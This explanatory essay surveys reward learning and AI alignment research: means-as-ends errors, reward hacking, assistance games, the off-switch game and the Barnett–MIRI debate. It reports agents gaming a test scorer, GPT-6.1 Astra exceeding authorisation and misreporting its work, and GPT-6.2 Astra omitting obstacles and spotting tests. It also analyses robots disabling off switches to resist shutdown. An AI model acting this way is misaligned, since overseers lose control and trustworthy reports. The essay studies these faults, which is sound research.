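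*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines what happens when a method for inferring goals mistakes a means for an end. In its everyday example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that infers she enjoys vegetables will cook more of them, but she would much rather it found a healthier ice cream.

Their mathematical example has three states. In the waiting state, the agent earns nothing and has a small chance at each step of reaching a chore. It loses 1 point for each step it spends on the chore, which leads to the goal. There it receives a large reward and returns to waiting. If the chance is 1% and the reward is 200 points, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 199 points, or about 1.95 a step.

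A person who understands this will be very pleased to see the agent reach the chore, because the goal is one step away. If she compares single steps by how promising they are, standard reward learning assigns a reward of 0 to waiting, about 195 to the chore and about 198 to the goal. An agent trained on these rewards stays at the chore forever. Under the learned reward, it collects 195 a step, compared with fewer than 4 for going round the cycle. Under the true reward, it loses 1 point a step, the worst possible result.

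Potential shaping also rewards progress, but it subtracts the bonus when the agent leaves. Here the agent gets the bonus again at every step, so even a small mistake in the learned reward is enough to make it stay. If the learned reward for the chore were only 10, the agent would still get more reward by staying there than by going round.

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a real case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder to get to a key. A program trained on people's comparisons climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped there.

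Marklund and colleagues expect serious trouble when the agent can't return to the goal often but can easily stay somewhere promising that has little value in itself. Otherwise, a reward for progress may help, as it did in *Enduro*. The obvious correction is to change the model of the person. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) score each clip by the reward earned during it plus the reward the person expects afterwards. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate these two rewards perfectly.

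A person's expectations may also be wrong, as with the walker who thought the café was open. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) shows that such false beliefs can mislead standard methods of learning from feedback too.

### Agents that worked on the scorer

The clearest recent evidence from leading models comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at the AI evaluation and safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026),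 the agents found a way to cheat within hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

This looks like goal misgeneralisation if training rewarded high scores and the agents kept pursuing them where the designers wanted an honest attempt. But training could equally have directly rewarded tricking a scorer, in which case the agents were repeating what had worked. We can't tell which happened from the published behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside researchers to have enough access to study the training data, and suggests removing parts of it to see how the behaviour changes.

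This incident shows that a capable system may put a lot of effort into the scoring itself. But the scorer was an automatic check on a technical task, so the incident is weak evidence about rewards learned from human judgements. The GPT-4o update that flattered users is more relevant to those, because part of its reward came from people's ratings.

### Which remedies help?

Varied training data is the best-supported remedy for goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find it anywhere. Variation helped less in a maze where Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within one corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.

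*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare examples may not be enough. If the coin is away from the wall in one training level in 1,000, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.01 points a level on average, and ordinary training may never correct so small a loss. The paper favours training on *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score in the same level. Regret in the rare level can be as high as 10 points, so a method that looks for the highest regret will keep choosing that level. In the paper's tests on small grids, such methods were more robust than ordinary varied training, though not perfect. They still need a set of levels in which the coin's position can vary, so somebody has to think of varying it.

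To limit overoptimisation, designers often train several reward models and distrust answers whose scores vary widely between models. Suppose five models give the tablecloth 10, 3, 9, 2 and 11, and a properly cleared table 6, 6, 5, 7 and 6. The tablecloth has the higher average, 7 against 6. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average lowers the tablecloth to 2.8 and the cleared table only to 5.3. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses this kind of variation, along with differences between human ratings, to discount rewards. The method assumes that the reward's errors are large only where the uncertainty is large. That could easily be false on the feeding task, where models trained on the same recordings might all score behind the head highest. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles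 reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

Limiting the optimisation works even when all the models share a mistake, but only if the limit is in the right place. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It didn't improve the true score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a gentler selection method that favours high-scoring answers without always taking the top one. With an imperfect reward model, there is a best amount of softening, but finding it requires some idea of how wrong the reward model is.

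Very capable systems may need limits to prevent catastrophe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an untrained robot that moves at random, which falls over harmlessly, with a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward, which may rearrange the world into something nobody could live in. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will behave more like the superintelligent robot unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

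The proof assumes that the agent finds the plan that maximises its reward, and that most extreme outcomes are about equally worthless to people. Current systems optimise far less thoroughly, but their developers are working to make them more capable while the rewards remain imperfect.

Repeated feedback, which the program playing *Pong* also needed, helps with both failures. People who saw the feeding robot move its spoon behind someone's head would mark it down immediately. A developer could also use people's judgements to tell where her model is on Gao and colleagues' curve. If people start to prefer answers from last week's version, the training has gone too far. But this relies on people noticing the decline, and training on their approval can make bad answers more convincing.

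## Does it help if the machine stays uncertain and asks?

Overoptimisation does harm because the machine treats a learned reward as the goal itself. A group at Berkeley that includes Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposes that a machine should instead treat every demonstration, comparison and instruction as evidence about what somebody wants, and let its remaining uncertainty affect what it does. A household robot that is only 60% sure its owner wants the jigsaw moved would then have a reason to ask her before touching it.

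### Teaching instead of performing

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches her. Its aim is always to get her as much reward as it can.

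The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she does the task as well as she can, as if the robot weren't watching. In an assistance game, she may do it slightly worse if that shows the robot more about what she wants, because *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out that a better-informed robot will be more helpful to her.

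Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51, and the robot expects an ordinary demonstration.

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
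| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 |

An ordinary demonstrator makes two staples, and the robot can't tell from this how slight her preference is. A teacher makes one of each, which lowers her payoff by 0.02 now but raises it by 4.1 later.

In a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions, the expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator trying to teach also visited other good areas, and the robot did better afterwards. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found a much faster way to solve assistance games and saw the same teaching behaviour in larger ones (*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

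The simulated teachers knew how the robot learned, but a real owner may not. A robot that expects to be taught can also misread someone who is just doing the task. If that person made two staples, the robot would conclude that they clearly prefer staples, because a teacher with only a slight preference would have made one staple and one paperclip.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the robot is thinking of moving the jigsaw so that it can wipe the table. It believes there is a 60% chance that this is worth +1 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −2. It has three options:

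- acting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2
- doing nothing is worth 0
- asking her is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, if she knows the answer

Asking is best because the robot can go ahead when the plan is good and drop it when it isn't.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this calculation to a robot with an off switch. The robot can disable the switch and act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait to see whether the person presses the switch. With the numbers above, these options are worth −0.2, 0 and 0.6. The paper proves that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. But the robot has to treat her decision as information about the plan. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would have no advantage.

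Questions take up people's time, but the robot can count each interruption as a loss. If that loss is 0.2, asking about the jigsaw is still worth 0.4. But if the robot were 95% sure that the owner wanted it moved, acting would be worth 0.85 and asking 0.75, so it should go ahead. A robot with accurate probabilities would therefore ask about the jigsaw but not about every plate. Designers could make the robot defer more by making it less sure than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this made it less useful, especially when it had many options.

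The owner may also give the wrong answer. If she is right 90% of the time, asking is worth 0.46 instead of 0.6 to the robot that is 60% sure. For the robot that is 95% sure, asking is worth 0.845, slightly less than acting, even with no penalty for asking, so by its own calculation it should act without consulting her.

A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that when people make mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of what they want can do better by deciding when to obey than by always obeying. But the same reasoning makes an overconfident robot hard to stop. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is fallible,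 a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

A reward function that a programmer has written down can be evidence too. When she writes it, she has particular situations in mind, and she checks that it works in those. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore have the robot infer what she really wanted from what she wrote and where she tested it. They assume that

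P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β·V)

where V is how good the resulting behaviour is, by the true reward, in the situation she tested. This is the Boltzmann-rational rule again, with all the reward functions she could have written as the options.

In an experiment on inverse reward design, a simulated designer wrote a reward for a robot that had to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer's test map contained no lava, but the maps on which the robot later had to work were 5% lava. A robot that took the reward literally could drive through the lava. A robot using inverse reward design inferred that a reward penalising lava would have produced the same behaviour on the test map, so the robot couldn't trust the score its own reward gave to lava.

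Being uncertain about the reward isn't enough to keep a robot safe. Suppose a shortcut across lava saves 2 points, and the robot thinks the lava itself is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The shortcut is then worth −8, 2 or 12, which averages 2, so a robot that maximises the average will take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst case in a sample of plausible rewards, so it went around the lava.

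When the robot had a feature for each kind of terrain, this method avoided the lava reliably. In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava and saw only 50 raw measurements of each square, but it still avoided lava much better than the literal robot. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

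A robot that plans for the worst case will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. In the shortcut example, asking someone who knows about lava would be worth (0 + 2 + 12) / 3 ≈ 4.7, compared with 0 for always going round.

### Helping to build an unknown house

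For years, assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, because planning under uncertainty about the goal takes so much computation. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, set in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person can see a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to infer the design from what she builds. They share a score, gaining a point for each block correctly placed or removed and losing a point for each mistake.

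There are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, too many for the assistant to keep a separate probability for each, so it uses a neural network to estimate which type of block belongs in each position and to predict what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses these predictions to simulate the results of different moves. If the assistant is 70% sure that a block belongs somewhere, placing it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If it is 40% sure, placing the block is worth −0.2 points on average, so it does better to wait and watch.

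A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points.

Laidlaw and colleagues also needed a simulated person for the assistant to train with. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, trained a network to copy them, and combined it with planning. Assistants trained with simulated people who were close to perfectly rational did worst, which is more evidence that the model of the person matters.

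They compared the result with two assistants trained by imitation. One predicted what the person would do next and did it for her. The other had further training to copy an expert human helper. The table shows the results with a simulated person.

| Assistant | Blocks the person placed or removed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person | 240 | 2.3% |
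| Copies a human helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real people then each built a house alone and with each of three helpers. They rated the assistant that copied a human helper 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human helper 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others itself.

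This is good evidence that an assistance game can work with a huge number of goals. It is weaker evidence that the method beats imitation in general, since the copying assistant learned from only about nine sessions with a human helper. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare the method with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to this game. Their assistant practised on houses from the same collection as the test houses, so it had already learned a lot about what people build. It also couldn't ask questions in words.

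### When the true goal isn't on the list

A robot can only become confident in goals that it considers possible. Suppose it assumes that its owner wants the table cleared either quickly or quietly, but she wants it left alone because there is a jigsaw on it. Each time she tells the robot to stop, it interprets this as a complaint about noise, which it considers three times as likely if she wants quiet than if she wants speed. After four complaints, it has gone from even odds to 99% sure that she wants quiet. It then stops asking and quietly clears the table, including the jigsaw.

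*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how such a robot could ignore an order to shut down. In its example, a risky plan is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe plan is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot believes the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than 1, so the robot chooses the risky plan whatever its owner says. That plan turns out to be worth −50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points, more than anyone could gain from the robot in the other cases.

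If the programmers make the robot obey every shutdown order regardless of its calculations, the owner can get 0.9 points on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the switch if it can find a way.

The natural reply is to have the robot consider more goals. Russell argues that it should never rule out the true goal, but that a small error would be tolerable. If the best goal on its list gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without its help. Carey objects that the robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no computer can reason about every possible set of values.

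A robot could also check for signs that its list is incomplete. In one proposal that Carey discusses, the robot obeys the person for a fixed number of steps, then tests how well its model predicts her orders. If she tells the robot to stop when it is silent, for example, it should doubt that she is complaining about noise. Carey warns that a system protected against some kinds of error will remain vulnerable to others.

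### When there is nothing left to learn

The value of asking falls to zero as the machine becomes certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that uncertainty therefore can't ensure that a machine will let people switch it off. They call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine seems to have a reason to defer to people while it doesn't know the colour, but it can ask them, learn that the answer is red, and then get rid of them and make red paperclips. A capable machine could also foresee that it will learn the answer later, and resist being switched off in the meantime.

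Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their proof assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might do better to disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide. With an owner who is right 90% of the time, waiting for her decision on the jigsaw was worth 0.46. If the robot could reliably find out for itself without losing any value in the process, disabling the switch first would be worth 0.6.

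Russell replied that the paperclip machine could exist only if its designers had ruled out every goal that people actually have. He also saw no problem with a machine that keeps observing people, as long as the observation is certain to be harmless. If that isn't certain, the machine has a reason to ask permission. Yudkowsky answered that the machine will stop asking, even while it is still uncertain, once it expects that gathering more evidence would set back its goal more than the evidence would help. He also thinks that any learning rule people can currently write down would leave the machine with a goal far from theirs.

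Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of people's goals that nobody can correct. The work on ambiguous evidence and human error suggests it could, because standard methods can learn the wrong reward even from unlimited data. Uncertainty still protects people while the machine is learning, as long as its beliefs are reasonable. But people most need an off switch when the learning has gone wrong, and the argument from uncertainty doesn't cover that case.

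*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that no single reward for a machine to maximise can meet all five standard conditions for *corrigibility* (roughly, accepting correction and shutdown) across a broad class of problems. The paper proposes several rewards in order of priority, so that the machine considers its task only after the safety rewards are satisfied. Whether it accepts shutdown would then not depend on whether it has inferred the right goal, but someone would still have to specify the safety rewards correctly.

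### Do language models ask?

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages language models from asking questions, because it rewards them for single replies that people rate highly. A clarifying question may lead to a better answer later, but the rating covers only the question.

Measurements of how often models ask vary widely. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise ambiguous questions but rarely asked what the user meant. Anthropic's Claude models asked most often, but on no more than about 5% of ambiguous questions that came without context. Adding context made most models ask less.

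A low rate of asking isn't always a fault. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people following instructions rarely asked directly about ambiguous wording either. In one example, a language model did ask which of two possible meanings "the previous one" had in an instruction. But unresolved ambiguities can cause confusion later, and an agent that has deleted the wrong files can't fix that by asking afterwards.

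Training can raise the rate considerably. On a set of instructions called IN3, the agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6% of the instructions that left out something important. It judged correctly whether it needed to ask in about 84% of all cases, including complete instructions. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 5%, because the tests used different kinds of requests. IN3 also tests whether an agent notices missing details, and a robot that has wrongly concluded that its owner wants quiet would see nothing missing from "clear the table".

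## Do language models already know what people want?

A household robot would need to ask fewer questions if it already knew how people treat dinner tables. The methods described so far mostly start with a formula for how goals lead to choices, a list of features and almost no knowledge of people, whereas a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including complaints about flatmates and advice on loading a dishwasher.

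This knowledge works like a prior belief about goals. The robot in Scott Niekum's laboratory needed a few demonstrations to tell whether forks go to the left of plates or on one particular spot. Suppose a language model trained on text about table settings gives the first rule 99 times the probability of the second. One demonstration that fits both rules equally well leaves the odds at 99 to 1, so a robot using the model can set the next place correctly after that one demonstration.

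An owner who does want the fork on that spot will have more trouble showing it. Suppose she moves the plate and leaves the fork where it was, which is 19 times as likely if she cares about the spot as it is if she wants the fork beside the plate. The robot will still put the probability that she wants the fork beside the plate at 84%. A second demonstration of this kind will lower it to 22%.

Human writing also contains judgements about which behaviour is a mistake. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people need shared assumptions of this kind to tell someone's goals from her errors. A language model can pick up many of them from text, because people call a dropped plate an accident and write that they regret a second slice of cake. A designer who relies on this still assumes that what people write is a good guide to what they want, but that assumption covers far more cases than the Boltzmann-rational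 rule does.

### Working out one person's habits

*Inferring the Unspoken* tested whether models can learn what a particular person prefers, beyond what is typical. Each model acted as a household agent and got three unlabelled recordings of habits, followed by a vague instruction in a simulated room it hadn't seen. It then had to name the preference that applied.

The main experiments covered two kinds of preference. *Option-level* preferences are about how someone handles and stores things, such as keeping certain foods in the fridge. *Sequence-level* preferences are about the order of tasks, such as wiping a surface before putting anything on it. The table shows how often each model named the right preference.

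| Model and input | Option level: with / without recordings | Sequence level: with / without recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | 63% / 32% | 52% / 14% |
| GPT-5.5, text logs | 92% / 82% | 78% / 19% |
| ViViT, video | 9% / 9% | 4% / 4% |

ViViT is a video network with no language model, and the recordings made no real difference to its performance. GPT-5.5's task was easier than Gemini's because its logs listed every object and action exactly. The paper attributes most of the gap between these two models to the difficulty of working out from video what the person did.

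GPT-5.5 guessed 82% of the option-level preferences without seeing the person do anything, so most of its 92% score could have come from common sense. Common sense is least useful for people with unusual habits, who also have the most to gain from a robot that learns by watching. The sequence-level figures are better evidence of inference from behaviour, since GPT-5.5 guessed only 19% of those preferences beforehand.

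Gemini typically overlooked brief actions. Given recordings of someone who washes fruit before cutting it, the model often planned to cut the fruit without washing it. It did better when it first wrote down the preference and then planned from that description. On option-level tasks, where the right plan averaged about 16 steps, plans made directly from the recordings needed 8.7 steps added, removed or changed. This fell to 4.3 when the model wrote down the preference first, and to 0.2 when it was told the right preference. On sequence-level tasks, where plans had about 36 steps, 10.2 corrections were still needed even when the model was told the preference, so poor planning also contributed to the errors on those tasks.

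Some of what Gemini learned also depended on the room in the recordings. It named 68% of sequence-level preferences when tested in that room and 52% in a new one. All the people were simulated, with preferences the researchers had defined in advance, so real people's habits may be harder to name.

### Recognising a goal from part of a plan

*Goal recognition* puzzles allow a cleaner test, because each puzzle lists the possible goals and one of them is known to be right. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four language models puzzles about tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each model saw some of the actions in a plan, in order but with gaps, and had to pick the plan's goal from about 14 candidates on average.

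The researchers compared the models with an ordinary program based on *landmarks*, which are actions that anyone pursuing a given goal has to take. The program picks the goal for which it has seen the largest share of landmarks. Suppose making tea has four landmarks and making noodles has five, and both include filling the kettle and boiling it. After those two actions, tea scores 2/4 and noodles 2/5, so the program picks tea. If the person then opens a packet of noodles, noodles score 3/5 and the program switches to noodles.

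| Recogniser | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% |

An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those the recogniser tied for first. This rule makes GPT-OSS look more accurate than it was at the start, when it named 4.9 goals on average and the landmark program named 1.3. By the end, GPT-OSS named only 1.3 goals on average and was still right 97% of the time.

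GPT-4o was no better at identifying the goal after seeing the whole plan than after seeing a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues interpret this as reliance on the model's prior knowledge of such tasks. Its explanations often contradicted its scores, and in one case it stated that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did. It also tended to favour whichever goal was listed first. GPT-5.4 reasoned better but settled on a goal too early, and in one puzzle it got the final stack of ten blocks wrong even after seeing every action. Qwen often returned nothing.

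Surprisingly, GPT-OSS, a small open model, beat GPT-5.4. It wrote roughly six to nine times as much text per puzzle, so the difference may partly reflect how much working each model did. The prompt also required scores before the explanation, and the researchers leave open whether the reverse order would help. OpenAI's and Google's best models are now newer than the ones in these two studies, so the scores are probably out of date. But any model is still worth testing for a strong prior that new evidence fails to shift, and a test made up of typical people would miss this fault.

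### Checking guesses against a planner

Another approach uses the model only to suggest goals and has a separate program check them against the evidence. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, built a robot system that infers goals this way from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model writes candidate goals as short computer programs, which can express goals such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size". For each goal, a planner works out how someone with that goal would sensibly have acted, and the system scores the goal by how well it explains the demonstration. The model then uses the scores to revise its suggestions, and the process repeats.

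A goal scores higher if it explains details that would otherwise be coincidences. Suppose a person moves a mug onto a coaster and keeps it upright all the way. If only 5% of efficient ways of moving the mug would keep it upright, the demonstration is 20 times as likely if she also wanted it upright as if she only wanted it on the coaster. The planner also evaluates the alternatives she had, so a detour is evidence of a second aim only if a more direct route was available.

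The researchers tested the system on a real robot arm with four long sorting and tidying tasks. It found the right goal in three of the four tasks, whether it saw one demonstration or three. In new scenes, its plans satisfied the demonstrator's goal 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. These figures come from computer reconstructions, and the physical arm failed further attempts because it dropped objects or couldn't grip them.

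Without the planner's scores, the same vision-language model never identified the right goal, and its plans succeeded 10% of the time after three demonstrations, apparently by luck. Removing the detailed reconstruction of the scene from its input improved its results, but the best version without the scores was still 28 points behind the full system. Four tasks are too few to show how often the method would work in other homes, but the size of the gap suggests that a vision-language model can contain information about what people generally want and still be poor at identifying which of those wants explains a particular demonstration.

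In tests with simple shapes on a screen, Zandonati and colleagues also asked people to describe the goal. The system's best guess was right less often than people's answers. When it could offer five guesses, it was right as often as people were.

Related systems divide the work similarly. *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) trains one part of a model to propose intentions from a video and another to choose between them. It reports accuracy of up to 80%, about the same as people's. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) infers what someone cooking with a robot wants to make by combining her actions with a loose remark such as "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast". The remark narrows down the possible dishes, and seeing her fetch oats narrows them down further.

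### Writing goals down again

A language model that can interpret a loose remark can also interpret written instructions, so developers have gone back to writing goals down. The programmer who took points off for objects on the table had to foresee every way of cheating. She could now write "leave the room as a considerate guest would", and a language model would probably work out that the jigsaw should stay where it is.

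Language models have largely removed one obstacle to telling a machine to adopt friendly values once it is clever enough to understand them. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reasonably objected that somebody would have to put that instruction into code before the machine could interpret what the programmer meant. A language model can interpret the instruction before anyone has given it a goal in code.

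Anthropic publishes a long document called a constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, and OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec. A developer can use such a document in training much like a rubric. The document can leave a lot unsaid, because the model that judges answers against it fills in the rest.

That also means part of the goal now depends on the model's interpretation, which is harder to inspect. Two models given the same sentence could give different answers about whether a considerate guest would clear away a half-full glass of wine. In a 2017 talk, Soares warned against relying on instructions vague enough to cover much of human ethics, and recommended starting with precise goals of limited scope, as engineers do for other safety-critical systems.

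A model can also interpret a document correctly and still fail to follow it, so developers have to test its behaviour separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on training the model's values, followed by sections on whether it obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users.

### Was specifying values ever the hard part?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that language models had undermined part of the old case that AI alignment would be hard. He criticised MIRI, particularly Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger.

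One of their standard illustrations was Yudkowsky's story of a man who asks a genie to get his mother further from the centre of a burning building. The genie throws her out of it. The man also wanted her alive and unhurt, and Yudkowsky's point was that a wish would need to include all the judgements the man would make about the outcome. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, which he called "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes.

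Barnett calls the task of capturing those judgements *value identification*. Solving it requires a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is. People must be able to use the function, so a machine that understood human values but lied about them or kept quiet wouldn't count. He argued that GPT-4 was already close to being such a function. Anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask whether that outcome was good, and the answer was usually about as sensible as an ordinary person's.

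As Barnett paraphrases it, MIRI replied that he had misidentified the difficulty. They had always expected an advanced AI to understand people, and thought the hard part was getting it to care. Bensinger had written an essay on this called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Soares said he thought most of the problem was directing a powerful mind toward any goal at all, rather than choosing the goal.

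Barnett agreed that GPT-4 might not care about human values, and said he had never claimed otherwise. He replied that MIRI had described two hard problems, writing down what people value and making a machine pursue it, but that its account of what it had meant included only the second. He also read Bensinger's essay differently. In his reading, the genie cares a great deal about the goal its programmers wrote and pursues it exactly, but doesn't care what they intended to write. A better written goal would help with that, and so would a model that can supply one.

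Barnett seems to have the stronger case on the history. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", and the genie and broom stories are about goals that leave things out. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect machines to handle language this well so early.

The claim about the future is less well supported. Barnett asked for a function about as good as an ordinary person's judgement, and thought it unreasonable to demand more. That may be enough for advice or for checking a robot's plan. But ordinary people can be fooled, and a system that searches hard for high scores could exploit a language model's mistakes just as it exploits a reward model's. GPT-4's good answers about familiar situations are therefore limited evidence of how well it would judge the strange plans a much more capable system might propose.

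### Models that overstep

OpenAI's recent experience suggests that understanding instructions better doesn't necessarily make a model follow them more faithfully, so understanding may not be most of the problem. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. In some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

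The model had improved in another respect. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it was better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

A made-up example shows how training could produce both faults. Suppose a model can finish a task 90% of the time by using an outside service without permission, and 30% of the time by sticking to what the user allowed. Finishing earns 1 point, and using the service loses 0.7. Overstepping then earns 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points on average and staying within bounds earns 0.3, so training favours staying within bounds. But if the judge notices the outside service only half the time, the average penalty drops to 0.35 and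 overstepping earns 0.55. The judge is less likely to notice if the model's report leaves the service out, so training also rewards leaving it out. A heavier penalty would correct this, but it might also discourage steps the user would have been glad to allow.

Even if the model in this example knew exactly what the user wanted, its behaviour would still follow the reward. That supports MIRI's view of where the main difficulty now lies. It also shows that specification is still a problem, because somebody has to turn the user's wishes into a reward for training, and the reward here left out whatever the judge didn't see.

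Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whether something like this happened to GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that the company will look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour in later models built on the same base. The press reports don't establish that the model knew it was exceeding its authority. It may sometimes have misunderstood what the user allowed. Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation for the model's own inaccurate reports, because a model that thought it had permission would have less reason to leave anything out. Those inaccuracies could also arise without any aim to deceive, because training can favour flattering summaries just as it favours flattering answers.

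The inaccurate reports also matter for Barnett's argument, which requires a model whose judgements people can learn by asking. A model that misreports its own work is a poor judge of that work, even if it answers questions about burning buildings sensibly. A developer could ask a different model instead, but that model would need to see what the first one did.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow, so he takes similar scores as a sign of losing ground.
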